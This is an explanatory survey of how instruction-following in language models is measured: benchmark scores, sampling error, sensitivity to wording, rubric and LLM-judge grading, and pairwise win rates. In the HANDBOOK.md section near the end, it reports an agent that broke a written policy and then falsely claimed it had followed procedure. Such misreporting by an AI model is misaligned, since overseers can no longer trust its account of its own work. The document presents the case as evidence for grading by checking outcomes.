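Five weeks before the removal, the Allen Institute for AI, which created IFBench, published an article arguing that the benchmark had not saturated (Ai2, 2026). The article quotes Declan Jackson of Artificial Analysis, who said that progress had been uneven and that new models still did not always do well. The scores at the time support this, as they spanned almost 30 points, a wider range than is usual for a saturated benchmark. Grok 4.20 had 82.9%, three Gemini models had between 77% and 78%, GPT-5.5 had 75.9%, and the leading Claude models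 had between 54% and 59%.

These scores didn't follow general ability, however. Claude Opus 4.7 was practically tied with Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview on the Intelligence Index, but about 20 points behind it on IFBench. Jackson's explanation was that developers put much more effort into coding and tool use, and that training for those rarely improves precise instruction-following. If he is right, a model's IFBench score may depend heavily on whether its developer trained it for this kind of constraint. Some models may also give more weight to a good answer and less to an odd constraint, in which case a lower score would partly reflect different priorities. The leaderboard can't separate these explanations.

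The top score also barely rose between May and November, from 82.9% to 83.3%. This might mean that the remaining prompts are very hard, that some of them or their verifiers are faulty, or that developers had stopped working on the benchmark.

### How much of a score is chance?

The prompts in a benchmark are a sample of the prompts that its creators could have written, and a different sample would give a slightly different score. If a model passes a share $p$ of $n$ prompts, the usual 95% margin of error is

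$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1 - p)}{n}}.$$

At 80% accuracy, the margin of error is 3.4 points on IFEval's 541 prompts and 4.5 points on IFBench's 300. Halving it would require four times as many prompts.

Because both scores contain error, the margin for a difference between two models is about 1.4 times the margin for a single score, if the errors are independent. For two models near 80% on IFBench, that is 6.4 points. Grok 4.3's lead of 0.4 points in November is well within that margin and amounts to little more than one question out of 294. A gap of 25 points between a Grok model and a Claude model is far too large to be sampling error.

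The same calculation applies to the results for Tülu 3. DPO raised its IFEval score by 8.3 points, clearly more than chance would explain. Its IFBench score rose 4.8 points, from 20.7 to 25.5, but with 300 prompts the margin of error for that difference is about 6.7 points. The IFBench gain is therefore only weak evidence that DPO helped the model with unfamiliar constraints.

An evaluator who has the results for each prompt can compare two models more precisely, because both answered the same prompts. Only the prompts on which their results differ affect the comparison. Suppose two models get the same result on 270 of 300 prompts, and of the other 30, the first wins 18 and the second wins 12. The first leads by 2 points, with a margin of error of about 3.6 points rather than 6.4. If they had differed on 90 prompts and split them 48 to 42, the lead would still be 2 points, but the margin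 of error would be about 6.2. Readers can't do this calculation for leaderboards that publish only overall scores.

Scores also vary by chance because a model can respond differently to the same prompt. Balachandran and colleagues ran several models three times with identical settings, including a temperature of zero, which should make a model choose the most probable token every time. On a sample of IFEval prompts, the three runs of Gemini 1.5 Pro disagreed 14% of the time, while two Llama models and Mistral Large were almost perfectly consistent. The margins above already allow for this variation in a single run. Averaging several runs, as Artificial Analysis does, reduces it, but doesn't reduce the uncertainty from having a limited number of prompts.

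The margin of error covers only what would happen with more prompts of the same kind. Three other studies changed the kind of prompt.

### The same constraint in different words

In October 2026, Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording*, tested whether models follow a constraint equally well when it is phrased differently. They wrote 100 short factual or explanatory requests and required answers of exactly 5, 8, 10 or 12 words. They then expressed this requirement in several ways, keeping the request, the number, the verifier and the model settings the same. Thirteen models responded three times to each version. The researchers left two Gemini models out of the main analysis because their saved responses almost never passed under any wording, which gives these results for the other eleven:

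| Wording (N is the required number) | Responses with exactly N words |
|---|---|
| Do not fail to answer using exactly N words | 50.1% |
| Answer using exactly N words | 49.5% |
| Avoid giving an answer that is not exactly N words | 46.9% |
| Never use more or fewer than N words | 40.8% |
| Do not use more or fewer than N words | 39.0% |
| Avoid using any number of words other than N | 28.9% |

The plain wording and the last one differ by 20.5 points (95% interval 12.9 to 29.0). The plain wording scored 49.2% when repeated in a second experiment, so the baseline was stable.

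Negative phrasing alone can't explain why compliance varies with wording. Models handled the double negative "Do not fail to answer using exactly N words" as well as the plain version. In a further experiment with nine of the models, two other positive sentences also lowered compliance, from 54.9% with the plain wording to 48.2% with "Your answer should consist of a total of exactly N words" and 36.7% with "The total number of words in your answer should be exactly N". The last figure is close to the 33.8% for "Avoid using any number of words other than N". Sentence length and the position of the number also seem to matter.

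To check whether people understood the sentences differently, the researchers also asked five annotators whether each version required exactly N words. Every version got at least 90% agreement. All five agreed about both the plain wording and "Your answer should have no length other than N words", but models complied with the second 12.2 points less often. Five people is a small group, but ambiguous wording seems unlikely to explain a difference that large.

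Rewording the instruction also changed which models scored best. With "Use no word count except N", overall compliance fell to 18.7%, and 24.1% of the pairs of models changed order compared with the plain wording. Claude Opus 4.8 dropped from first to fifth, while DeepSeek V4 Pro rose from seventh to third. Some reversals would happen even if the same test were repeated, because models with similar scores can easily swap places. But a developer who tested with only one of these wordings could well have picked a different model than with the other.

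The effect was not limited to counting words in a whole response. Zhan and colleagues tried three other constraints on a smaller group of six models:

| Constraint | Plain wording | "Do not" wording | "Avoid" wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use a keyword exactly once | 77.4% | 55.3% | 44.3% |
| Write 8 to 12 words | 89.4% | 85.8% | 80.6% |
| Return only JSON with the required fields | 13.1% | 16.1% | 20.6% |

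With the "avoid" wording, models often left the keyword out, perhaps because they applied "avoid" to the keyword itself. The wider range of 8 to 12 words reduced the effect of wording, which makes sense if many failures are near misses. For JSON, a structured data format, the order was reversed. Nearly all the JSON failures were outputs that the program could not read as JSON. A verifier this strict would also reject valid JSON inside a Markdown code block, so the low scores may partly reflect the common habit of presenting JSON that way.

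These experiments have limits. Few users would write "Use no word count except 8", and the largest effects come from the most awkward sentences. The researchers also capped responses at 120 tokens and turned off GPT-5.5's reasoning. A model with room to draft an answer and count its words might be much less sensitive to the phrasing.

*Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025) introduced IFEval++, which extends IFEval with "cousin" prompts that differ slightly from one another, and found that the 46 models tested often performed unreliably across them. Zhou and colleagues had varied the phrasing in the original IFEval, but they included only one version of each prompt. An average over many phrasings is fairer than a score from one template, but it doesn't show whether a model would fail the same prompt if it were reworded.

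### Many constraints at once

A prompt in IFEval has at most three constraints, while a company's instructions to a customer-service assistant could easily contain a dozen. If a model meets each constraint with probability $p$, independently of the others, it meets all $k$ of them with probability $p^k$. A model that meets each constraint 95% of the time would then meet all ten constraints in a prompt about 60% of the time ($0.95^{10} \approx 0.60$). To meet all ten 90% of the time, it would need to meet each one about 99% of the time.

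*Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (Vasileva, August 2026) tested models on prompts with one to twelve constraints, drawn from 36 types that each have a verifier. In one prompt with four constraints, a short essay about renewable energy must never use the letter "e", have exactly three paragraphs, use only words of up to eight letters, and include "solar", "carbon" and "wind". A program rejected combinations it found impossible and put the constraints in random order.

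Across 15 models, the share of single constraints met fell gradually as prompts got longer. A simple formula fits this decline well:

$$\text{share met with } k \text{ constraints} \approx 72.0\% \times 0.922^{\,k-1}.$$

Vasileva's fit to prompts with one to eight constraints gave predictions for nine to twelve that were off by only 0.2 points on average. With eight constraints, models met about 41% of the individual constraints but met all eight in only 5.7% of prompts. So adding constraints makes each one harder to meet and creates more chances to fail.

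The results for individual models differ enormously. The averages below cover prompts with between one and twelve constraints:

| Model | Prompts with all constraints met | Single constraints met | Number of constraints at which success on the whole prompt first falls below 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 64.2% | 79.8% | 7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 49.6% | 67.0% | 6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 39.4% | 42.1% | 4 |
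| Claude Opus 4.6 | 31.6% | 55.6% | 3 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 12.4% | 46.4% | 2 |

Twelve of the 15 models fell below a 50% success rate with three constraints or fewer. The scores are low partly because some constraints are hard, such as writing a palindromic sentence or one that correctly states its own word count. Even with a single constraint, the average success rate was 70.7%. The results therefore don't mean that a typical model will fail half the time when a user sets three ordinary constraints.

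Some models' scores may also be too low because they often left out the required tags around their final answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro used the tags only 47% of the time, Kimi K2.6 67% and DeepSeek V4 Pro 73%. When the tags were missing, the verifier scored the whole response, which could include the model's working and so easily break a word limit. Leaving out the tags is also a failure to follow instructions, but not the one the verifier was meant to measure.

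Vasileva also tested whether particular constraints interfere with each other. Within each model, failures were nearly independent, with an average correlation of 0.067 between pairs of constraints. The strongest correlations were between constraints that depend on the same feature of the response. For example, a model that writes the wrong number of sentences will probably fail every constraint that depends on that number.

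When results are averaged over different models, the share of prompts on which every constraint is met can be much higher than the average success rate per constraint suggests. If failures were independent and every constraint had a 41% chance of success, a model would meet all eight less than 0.1% of the time, but the overall result is 5.7%. Suppose one model meets each constraint 90% of the time and another 10%. Their average is 50%, and $0.5^8$ is only 0.4%, but the first model meets all eight 43% of the time, so the two together average about 22%. Predictions for long prompts are therefore better made by multiplying success rates for one model at a time, ideally with a separate rate for each constraint.

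Some constraints also held up much better than others. Averaged over all prompts, models avoided a forbidden word 90% of the time and included required words 80% of the time. They produced the right number of paragraphs every time when this was the only constraint, but only 40% of the time overall. With each added constraint, structural constraints lost about twice as much of their original success rate as vocabulary constraints did. A plausible reason is that including a word takes one decision, while the number of paragraphs depends on the whole response.

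Telling models to plan before writing did not change how many constraints they could handle. Letting them check and revise their response, or giving them five attempts and counting the best, raised that number by only one or two. Choosing the best of five attempts also requires a verifier for every constraint, which users rarely have.

The benchmark includes 444 prompts that are impossible to satisfy, such as one that requires the word "telephone" and forbids the letter "e". No model passed any of them, which is a useful check on the verifiers. When a required word contained a forbidden letter, models tended to include the word anyway.

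### Instructions that go against training habits

IFEval's constraints mostly fit the way assistants already write. Models often use bullet points and headings anyway, so a request for bullet points is easy to follow. In *Inverse IFEval*, Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2025) instead tested requests for things that training normally discourages. They looked for common patterns in SFT data, such as tidy formatting and comments in code, and designed eight types of question that go against them. The benchmark has 506 questions in English and 506 in Chinese.

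In one question, the model must give ten pieces of advice on building a good physique, without using separate paragraphs or lists. In others, it must make a set number of spelling mistakes, write code without comments, or give wrong answers to exactly half of ten easy questions. Another type of question contains a mistake that the model should notice. For example, two workshops make 36 and 40 televisions a day, and the model must choose how many they make in total in 20 days. The answer is 1,520, but the options run from 1,516 to 1,519. A good response should point this out instead of picking the closest option.

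The best model, OpenAI's o3 with high reasoning effort, scored 75.7% in English and 76.5% in Chinese. Rankings changed considerably from IFEval, although o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini stayed near the top of both. Among 15 models that the researchers ranked on both tests, Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct came fifth on IFEval and last on this one. Models that write out their reasoning before answering generally did better, but the two versions of this Qwen model show that the advantage depends on the type of question (English scores):

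| Type of question | Thinking version | Instruct version |
|---|---|---|
| All eight types | 54.2% | 40.3% |
| Give deliberately wrong answers | 58.4% | 21.9% |
| Avoid the usual formatting | 57.9% | 21.7% |
| Write code without comments | 79.7% | 85.4% |
| Notice a mistake in the question | 5.9% | 34.8% |

Each of these types has 41 to 99 English questions, so the difference of about 6 points on code could easily be chance. The other differences are too large for that. The thinking version was much better at departing from its usual response patterns and much worse at identifying questions with no correct option.

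The researchers attribute the failures to habits learned in SFT. This is plausible for formatting and deliberate mistakes, but the experiment compares finished models that differ in many ways, so it doesn't isolate the effect of SFT. The eight types also don't measure a single ability. In the television question, nobody tells the model to look for an error, and choosing the nearest option is arguably an attempt to follow the instruction as written. A total score that combines this with leaving out code comments is hard to interpret, so the scores for each type are more useful.

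*Inverse IFEval* compares its questions to IQ test puzzles, which rarely come up in daily life but may still measure something general. It doesn't claim that people often want these things. If a developer's users do want plain paragraphs or bare code, the relevant question types are worth testing directly.

A program can check for comments in code, but it can't easily tell whether a model noticed a flawed question or gave a wrong answer on purpose. The researchers therefore used LLM judges instead of verifiers. Their first judge agreed with human experts on 88% of validation responses. They raised agreement to 98% by choosing a different judge model for each type of question and rewriting the judges' instructions. Because they selected the judges for their accuracy against expert scores, agreement on new responses could be somewhat lower.

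## How are requirements graded that no program can check?

Suppose a shop asks a model to answer a customer's email respectfully and address the customer's second complaint. A program could search the reply for rude words or a product name, but it couldn't reliably tell whether the reply meets either requirement. Evaluators usually split such requirements into a rubric of yes-or-no questions and have a person or an LLM judge answer each one. In recent tests, different judges ranked models in almost the same order but disagreed about how many responses passed. Researchers have therefore tried to check as much as possible with programs, and for one set of long office tasks they needed no judge.

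### Splitting a request into criteria

Say the customer complained that her parcel was late and that the mug inside was chipped. The full instruction is "Reply to this customer. Thank her for writing, address her second complaint, and say what we will do and by when. Keep a respectful tone." A rubric for it might be:

1. Does the reply thank the customer for writing?
2. Does it address the chipped mug?
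3. Does it say what the shop will do?
4. Does it say by when?
5. Is the tone respectful throughout?

Writing the rubric settles some questions before grading starts. Criterion 2 names the mug, so the grader doesn't have to work out which complaint came second. The word "respectful" is still vague, though. Qin, Song and colleagues (2024), in *InFoBench*, describe the same problem with a request for a questionnaire that helps hotel guests write reviews, because people don't easily agree on what counts as helpful. For their own prompts, one expert wrote the criteria and another confirmed that each was clear and covered only one thing.

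Splitting a grade into separate criteria seems to make graders more consistent. Qin and colleagues asked three experts to rate responses from five models on a scale of 1 to 5, and then to grade the same responses criterion by criterion. The experts agreed more often when using the criteria, particularly on the harder prompts. But they always gave the overall rating first, so they knew the responses better when they graded the criteria, which may explain some of the higher agreement.

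### How the early benchmarks added up the answers

InFoBench has 500 prompts with 2,250 criteria. Its score is simply the share of all criteria that the responses meet:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\sum_{i,j} r_{i,j}}{\sum_i m_i},$$

where $m_i$ is the number of criteria for prompt $i$, and $r_{i,j}$ is 1 if the response meets criterion $j$ and 0 if it doesn't. Small deviations count as failures. If a prompt asks for ten one-sentence hotel reviews and one of them has two sentences, the response fails that criterion. Prompts with more criteria also count for more. The hard prompts make up about half of the benchmark but have 69% of the criteria.

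Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *FollowBench*, start with a simple request and add one constraint at a time, up to five. "Recommend 5 films to me" becomes "Recommend me 5 Chinese films", and the next version also requires films released before 1990. For $m$ prompts with $n$ constraints each, they calculate a hard and a soft satisfaction rate:

$$\text{hard} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\prod_{j=1}^{n} s_{i,j}, \qquad \text{soft} = \frac{1}{mn}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{j=1}^{n} s_{i,j},$$

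where $s_{i,j}$ is 1 if the response to prompt $i$ meets constraint $j$. The product is 1 only if the response meets every constraint, so these two rates correspond to prompt-level and instruction-level accuracy in IFEval. FollowBench also counts how many levels in a row a model passes, starting from the easiest. A model that passes levels 1, 2, 4 and 5 scores 2, because it failed level 3. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 averaged around three.

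*ComplexBench* (2024), by Wen, Ke and colleagues, includes prompts whose parts depend on one another, such as a chain of steps or a choice between two cases, and its score takes these dependencies into account. In the shop example, a promise to do something is of little use if it has nothing to do with the mug. A dependency rule would count criteria 3 and 4 as met only if the reply also meets criterion 2. This can change which reply is better:

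- Reply A: "Thank you for writing. We are very sorry that your parcel was late and will refund the postage by Friday."
- Reply B: "Mugs chip. We'll send another one by Friday."

| | Reply A | Reply B |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Thanks the customer | Yes | No |
| 2. Addresses the mug | No | Yes |
| 3. Says what the shop will do | Yes | Yes |
| 4. Says by when | Yes | Yes |
| 5. Respectful tone | Yes | No |
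| Share of criteria met | 80% | 60% |
| Share met if 3 and 4 depend on 2 | 40% | 60% |
| All criteria met | No | No |

Reply A scores higher on the plain share of criteria met, Reply B scores higher under the dependency rule, and both fail under an all-or-nothing rule. Careful wording can have the same effect as a dependency rule. If criterion 3 required the reply to say what the shop will do about the mug, Reply A would fail it under any rule. All three rules give every criterion the same weight, although the shop probably cares more about the mug than about the thank-you.

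### AdvancedIF and ComplexIF

People wrote the prompts and criteria for *AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025), and an LLM judge uses the criteria to grade responses. Some prompts are conversations, and some have a system prompt, a message in which a developer sets the assistant's role and standing rules.

In *ComplexIF*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark with two splits. For the rubric split, they gave Claude Opus 4.6 examples from AdvancedIF and had it write new tasks with the same kinds of criteria. This split has 1,471 tasks with an average of 6.8 criteria each. Programs check about a fifth of the criteria, and LLM judges check the rest.

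The verifier split has 1,245 conversations, each with one to three constraints from IFBench stated at different points. The tested model writes only the final response, which must meet every constraint, including those from several messages earlier. To remove impossible tasks, the researchers kept only those that a strong model (Opus 4.6, or GPT-5.4 for most of the verifier split) solved at least once in eight attempts.

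The table gives the share of tasks on which each model met every constraint or criterion. The rubric scores are averages over three LLM judges.

| Model | Verifier split | Rubric split |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 48.4% | 72.9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 36.2% | 70.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 31.5% | 76.5% |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 28.8% | 64.0% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 27.5% | 65.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26.2% | 71.5% |
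| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 25.6% | 69.7% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 23.5% | 61.8% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 22.2% | 63.7% |
| Qwen3.5 35B-A3B | 20.1% | 61.8% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 18.2% | 60.1% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 15.8% | 56.8% |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 14.8% | 53.0% |
| Qwen3 32B | 11.9% | 55.4% |

On average, models met 90.6% of individual rubric criteria but only 37.5% of individual verifier constraints. IFBench's constraints were chosen to be difficult, so this gap doesn't show that tone is easier than format in general. In one conversation, the last word of each sentence had to be the first word of the next. Claude Opus 4.6 failed because it ended a sentence with "sea" and began the next with "Sea-light".

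Failures on the rubric split look different. In one task, the system prompt said that the assistant's knowledge of social media ended in early 2023 and that it should admit this if asked about later trends. When the user asked for hashtags popular in June 2024, Gemini 3.1 Pro presented "the absolute latest playbook" instead of admitting this limit. The response still met five of its six criteria because it had the right tone, a hashtag and an emoji.

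The table doesn't compare all models on equal terms. The Claude and Gemini models reasoned before answering, while the researchers turned reasoning off for the open models (except GPT-OSS 120B, where it can't be turned off). With reasoning on, Qwen3.5 27B scored 37.6% on the verifier split, which would put it second.

Opus 4.6's lead on the rubric split also calls for some caution, because the same model wrote those tasks, showed that they were solvable and served as one of the judges. It still came first under the other two judges, but its lead over Gemini 3.1 Pro was 6.0 points when it judged the responses itself, 3.2 with GPT-OSS 120B and 1.6 with GPT-5.5. With 1,471 tasks, the margin of error for a difference between two models is about 3 points.

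### How much a score depends on the judge

All three judges graded the same responses, so any differences in their scores come from the judges. Averaged over the 14 models, the share of tasks passed was 68.1% with Claude Opus 4.6 as the judge, 64.3% with GPT-OSS 120B and 61.2% with GPT-5.5. A score of 65% is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which judge was used. The order of the models hardly changed, with rank correlations of at least 0.97 between judges.

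The judges were less consistent about individual criteria than the raw figures suggest. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 gave the same answer for 94.5% of the criteria they judged. But each answered "yes" about 90% of the time, so they would have agreed on about 85% by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.945 - 0.85}{1 - 0.85} \approx 0.63,$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. The other two pairs of judges had values of 0.57 and 0.53. Many of these disagreements probably cancel out over thousands of criteria, which would explain why the rankings are stable. They matter more to a developer who wants to know whether one particular reply was acceptable.

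A judge model can also become unavailable. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2024) point out in *Enhancing and Assessing Instruction-Following with Fine-Grained Instruction Variants* that after OpenAI retired the version of GPT-4 that several benchmarks had used as a judge, nobody could produce new scores comparable with the old ones.

### Asking about one constraint at a time

Xu and colleagues had the judge answer all of a task's criteria together. In *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (January 2026), Purpura, Wang and colleagues instead used a separate judge prompt for each constraint. They asked seven models to write texts such as marketing emails and product reviews, each with up to 20 constraints. Programs checked formatting and word choice. GPT-4o-mini judged eight constraints that were more subjective, such as using a given tone and avoiding contradictions. The researchers converted its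 1-to-10 scores to pass or fail.

Two experts then graded 250 of the responses. Their agreement with the judge was 0.82 and 0.83, compared with 0.94 with each other. So the judge was useful but clearly less reliable than a second expert.

Even these agreement figures may overstate the judge's accuracy. At least 99% of every model's responses passed the checks for avoiding contradictions and for having a clear purpose. If the agreement figures are simple percentages, a judge that answered "yes" every time would also have agreed with the experts most of the time on constraints like these. The high pass rates could mean that models rarely contradict themselves in a marketing email, or that GPT-4o-mini rarely detects it when they do. The ban on unsupported superlatives was more informative, with pass rates between 66% and 79%.

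*MCJudgeBench* (2026) tests judges on each constraint separately, using prompts from InFoBench and ComplexBench. Its labels include "yes", "no" and "partial"; "partial" would suit a reply that is polite except in its last sentence.

### Translating constraints into logic

Also in January 2026, Su, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification on Instruction Following of LLMs*, introduced NSVIF, a system that turns an instruction into a logical formula. If the shop would accept either a refund or a replacement, the formula for the reply could be

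$$\text{thanks} \land \text{mug} \land (\text{refund} \lor \text{replacement}) \land \text{date} \land \text{respectful},$$

where $\land$ means "and" and $\lor$ means "or". NSVIF works in four steps:

1. A language model lists the constraints and writes the formula.
2. It sorts the constraints into those that code can check, such as a word count, and those that depend on meaning, such as tone.
3. It writes a short program for each constraint of the first kind and a question for an LLM judge for each of the others.
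4. A logic solver called Z3 combines the answers into a verdict and identifies any constraint that failed.

Unlike IFEval, this approach doesn't require anyone to write the verifiers in advance. To test it, Su and colleagues collected 820 pairs of an instruction and a response, and in 391 of them the response followed the instruction. In the table, precision is the share of accepted responses that followed the instruction, recall is the share of correct responses that the method accepted, and F1 combines the two. All methods except the first, which is a calculated baseline, used GPT-4.1.

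| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept every response | 47.7% | 100% | 64.6% |
| LLM judge with two examples | 52.9% | 99.5% | 69.1% |
| LLM playing several roles that debate | 73.9% | 84.7% | 78.9% |
| NSVIF with an LLM checking every constraint | 80.9% | 87.5% | 84.0% |
| Full NSVIF | 94.2% | 95.4% | 94.8% |

The ordinary judge did barely better than accepting every response, and passed 347 of the 429 faulty ones. Splitting the instruction and using the solver account for more than half of NSVIF's improvement over this judge, and checking constraints with code accounts for the rest. GPT-4.1 tended to estimate word counts instead of counting the words.

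These results are better evidence about counting than about respect or helpfulness. The test set has eight types of constraint that code can check and only two, topic and tone, that depend on meaning. Su and colleagues chose those two because they are the least subjective, but an LLM still judges them. NSVIF rejected 18 correct responses, 12 of them because the LLM misjudged topic or tone.

NSVIF also needs a capable model. With GPT-4o-mini, its F1 score was 37.3%, compared with 66.6% for the same model as an ordinary judge. The small model misclassified at least one constraint in 508 of the 820 instructions. For example, it would check whether a text was about education by searching for the word "education".

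### Instructions that hold throughout a conversation

A customer who asks for short replies usually wants every later reply to be short. In ComplexIF, models met a constraint from the opening message as often as one given just before the final response, and conversations of ten user messages were no harder than conversations of four. Adding constraints made much more difference, with the average pass rate on the verifier split falling from 33.4% with one constraint to 12.5% with three.

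Longer conversations may be harder. Xu and colleagues cite *SEQUOR* (2026), in which accuracy fell over the course of 50-turn conversations, most of all when the user kept adding constraints.

ComplexIF also supplies the assistant's earlier replies, so the tested model never has to continue from its own mistakes. *One Battle After Another* (Jia, Shen and colleagues, 2025) presents EvolIF, in which the model writes every reply. A simulated user changes topic, returns to earlier ones, and adds, alters or drops constraints. Programs check nine of the 12 constraint groups, and an LLM judge checks the other three. The conversation continues until the model fails three turns in a row, so there is no fixed length for models to master.

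| Model | Average length in turns | Turns with every constraint met | Longest run of successful turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 19.3 | 14.1 | 8.8 |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 16.4 | 11.4 | 7.2 |
| MiniMax-M2 | 11.8 | 7.2 | 4.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 8.6 | 4.6 | 3.4 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 7.9 | 3.9 | 2.8 |

These are averages over 150 conversations. GPT-5 succeeded on 72.9% of its turns, so its chance of failing any one turn was $q = 0.271$. If failures were independent, the expected number of turns before three failures in a row would be

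$$\frac{q^{-3} - 1}{1 - q} \approx 68,$$

but its conversations lasted only 19 turns on average. The failures therefore came in clusters. A likely reason is that constraints stay in force, so a model that can't meet one of them will probably fail again on the next turn. The later turns may also simply be harder.

### Long office tasks without a judge

*HANDBOOK.md* (Panavas, Minus and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models obey a long written policy while doing office work. Each of the 65 tasks takes place in a fictional company with files, email, chat and sometimes a calendar or other services. The model acts as an agent, using these tools itself over many steps. The request is usually short, such as dealing with the day's unread emails, and the rules are in a company handbook of 20 to 124 pages. Every task has its own version of the handbook, so the model can't rely on having seen the rules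 before.

Programs do all the grading, by inspecting the files, messages and calendar entries that exist at the end rather than the agent's account of its work. In one task, the agent must schedule exit interviews for three departing employees in a calendar that already has 283 events. The programs check that the interviews are at the right times and that the calendar now has exactly 286 events, which catches unwanted additions. Of the benchmark's 824 criteria, 232 check that the agent did not do something forbidden.

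In the July 2026 results, Claude Fable 5 scored highest at its highest reasoning setting, meeting every criterion in 36.2% of attempts. It scored 34.2% at its default setting, and the best model from another company, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 23.5%. With four attempts at each of 65 tasks, the margin of error for the top score is between 6 and 12 points, depending on how similar the attempts at the same task are. The difference between the two Fable 5 settings is therefore too small to show which is better.

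The scoring rule also affects how models compare. Claude Opus 4.8 at its highest setting and GPT-5.5 were almost tied under the strict rule, at 21.9% and 21.5%. When Panavas and colleagues allowed one failed criterion per attempt, the scores rose to about 46% and 32%. Opus 4.8 more often missed only one criterion, though that criterion could be important, such as getting a manager's approval.

HANDBOOK.md shows that long, realistic tasks don't always need a judge. A program can check the result because the handbook determines what should happen and the result leaves a record. The program can confirm that the agent emailed the right person, but not that the email was respectful.

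Checking the record also avoids relying on what the agent says it did. In one task, the handbook forbade sending an insurer any lab result more than six months old. Gemini 3.5 Flash submitted the request without opening the lab file, which was a day too old. It then reported that it had handled the case "strictly according to the Standard Operating Procedure". Nearly every failed attempt that Panavas and colleagues read ended with a similar assurance, and a judge who saw only these reports could easily have passed the attempts.

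## How do pairwise comparisons become a win rate, and how far can the judge be trusted?

A win rate measures a model against one opponent, and Bradley–Terry scores can put results against many opponents on one scale. LLM judges agree with people often enough to rank models that differ clearly in quality. They are less reliable on close pairs, where the order in which the responses are shown can determine which one wins, and they often fail to notice when a response breaks a constraint. In a 2026 test of judges on instruction-following, the best judge did clearly worse than human annotators.

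### One evaluation from start to finish

Suppose a developer wants to know whether fine-tuning improved a model. The old and new versions respond to the same 100 prompts, and an LLM judge compares each pair of responses twice, once in each order. On 45 prompts the judge prefers the new version both times, and on 30 it prefers the old version both times. On the other 25 its verdict depends on the order. It picks whichever response comes first on 20 of them and whichever comes second on 5.

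In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) recommend counting a win only if the judge prefers the same response in both orders. Contradictory verdicts count as ties. With each tie worth half a win, the new version's win rate is (45 + 12.5)/100, or 57.5%. Using only one order would have given 65% with the new version always first, or 50% with it always second. Choosing the order at random for each prompt takes half as many judgments as using both orders and also gives 57.5% on average, but with more noise.

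The treatment of ties matters too. Leaving them out gives 45/75, or 60%, from the same verdicts.

### From many opponents to one scale

A win rate also depends on the opponent. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) reports that users preferred GPT-4 Turbo to Llama 2 13B in 81.2% of a sample of votes, and to GPT-3.5 Turbo in 76.3%. An expert who judged the same comparisons preferred GPT-4 Turbo in 86.9% and 89.4% of them, respectively, which makes Llama 2 13B the stronger opponent instead of GPT-3.5 Turbo. The samples were small, so this reversal may be due to chance.

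Fitting Bradley–Terry scores puts models with different opponents on one scale. Take four models with these results:

| Comparison | Result |
|---|---|
| A against B | A wins 75% |
| B against C | B wins 60% |
| D against C | D wins 75% |

A and D have the same win rate, but A's was against a better opponent. If C's score is 0, then B's is log(60/40), or 0.41. A's is 0.41 + log(75/25), or 1.50, and D's is 1.10. The model predicts that A would beat D about 60% of the time, although the two have never been compared directly.

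With more comparisons, no set of scores will reproduce every win rate exactly. The usual method picks the scores that make the observed choices most probable, by maximising

$$\sum_{\text{votes}} \log \text{sigmoid}(r_{\text{winner}} - r_{\text{loser}}).$$

Chatbot Arena, a public website that opened in spring 2023, ranks models this way. A visitor writes a prompt, reads responses from two unnamed models and votes for one of them, for a tie, or for "both are bad". The site reveals the names only after the vote. It shows closely matched pairs more often because they need more votes, and the fit weights each vote to correct for this. Chiang and colleagues also calculate a confidence interval for each score, and rank one model below another only if their intervals don't overlap.

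To check the votes, the researchers asked graduate students to judge some of the same comparisons and look up the facts. Users agreed with these experts 73% to 83% of the time, and the experts agreed with each other 79% to 90% of the time. Chiang and colleagues attribute most of the difference to users who missed factual errors. They also expect the site to attract mainly hobbyists and researchers, so its prompts may not resemble those of a company's customers.

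Bradley–Terry scores are purely relative. If users became harder to please, as *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) argues, more of them might vote "both are bad", but the scores would not necessarily change.

### MT-Bench, AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard

Human votes are too slow and expensive for a developer who wants to test a new version every day. Three benchmarks from 2023 and 2024 replaced the voters with GPT-4 or GPT-4 Turbo. MT-Bench has 80 questions, each with a follow-up, and the judge either compares two models' answers or rates one model's answers on a scale of 1 to 10. AlpacaEval compares every model with the same opponent (GPT-4 Turbo in the later version) on 805 prompts. The judge gives a probability that the model's response is better, and the win rate is the average of these probabilities.

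Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, created Arena-Hard by selecting 500 demanding prompts from 200,000 on Chatbot Arena. Each model faces an early version of GPT-4 in both orders, which gives 1,000 judgements. The judge uses a five-point scale, so a heavy defeat costs more than a narrow one. The researchers compared the three benchmarks on 20 models:

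| | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval (length-controlled) | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs of models with clearly different scores | 22.6% | 83.2% | 87.4% |
| Rank correlation with Chatbot Arena | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| Cost per model | $10 | $10 | $20 |

The correlations are almost the same, but MT-Bench could rarely separate two models with confidence. Arena-Hard probably had some advantage here because its prompts came from Chatbot Arena.

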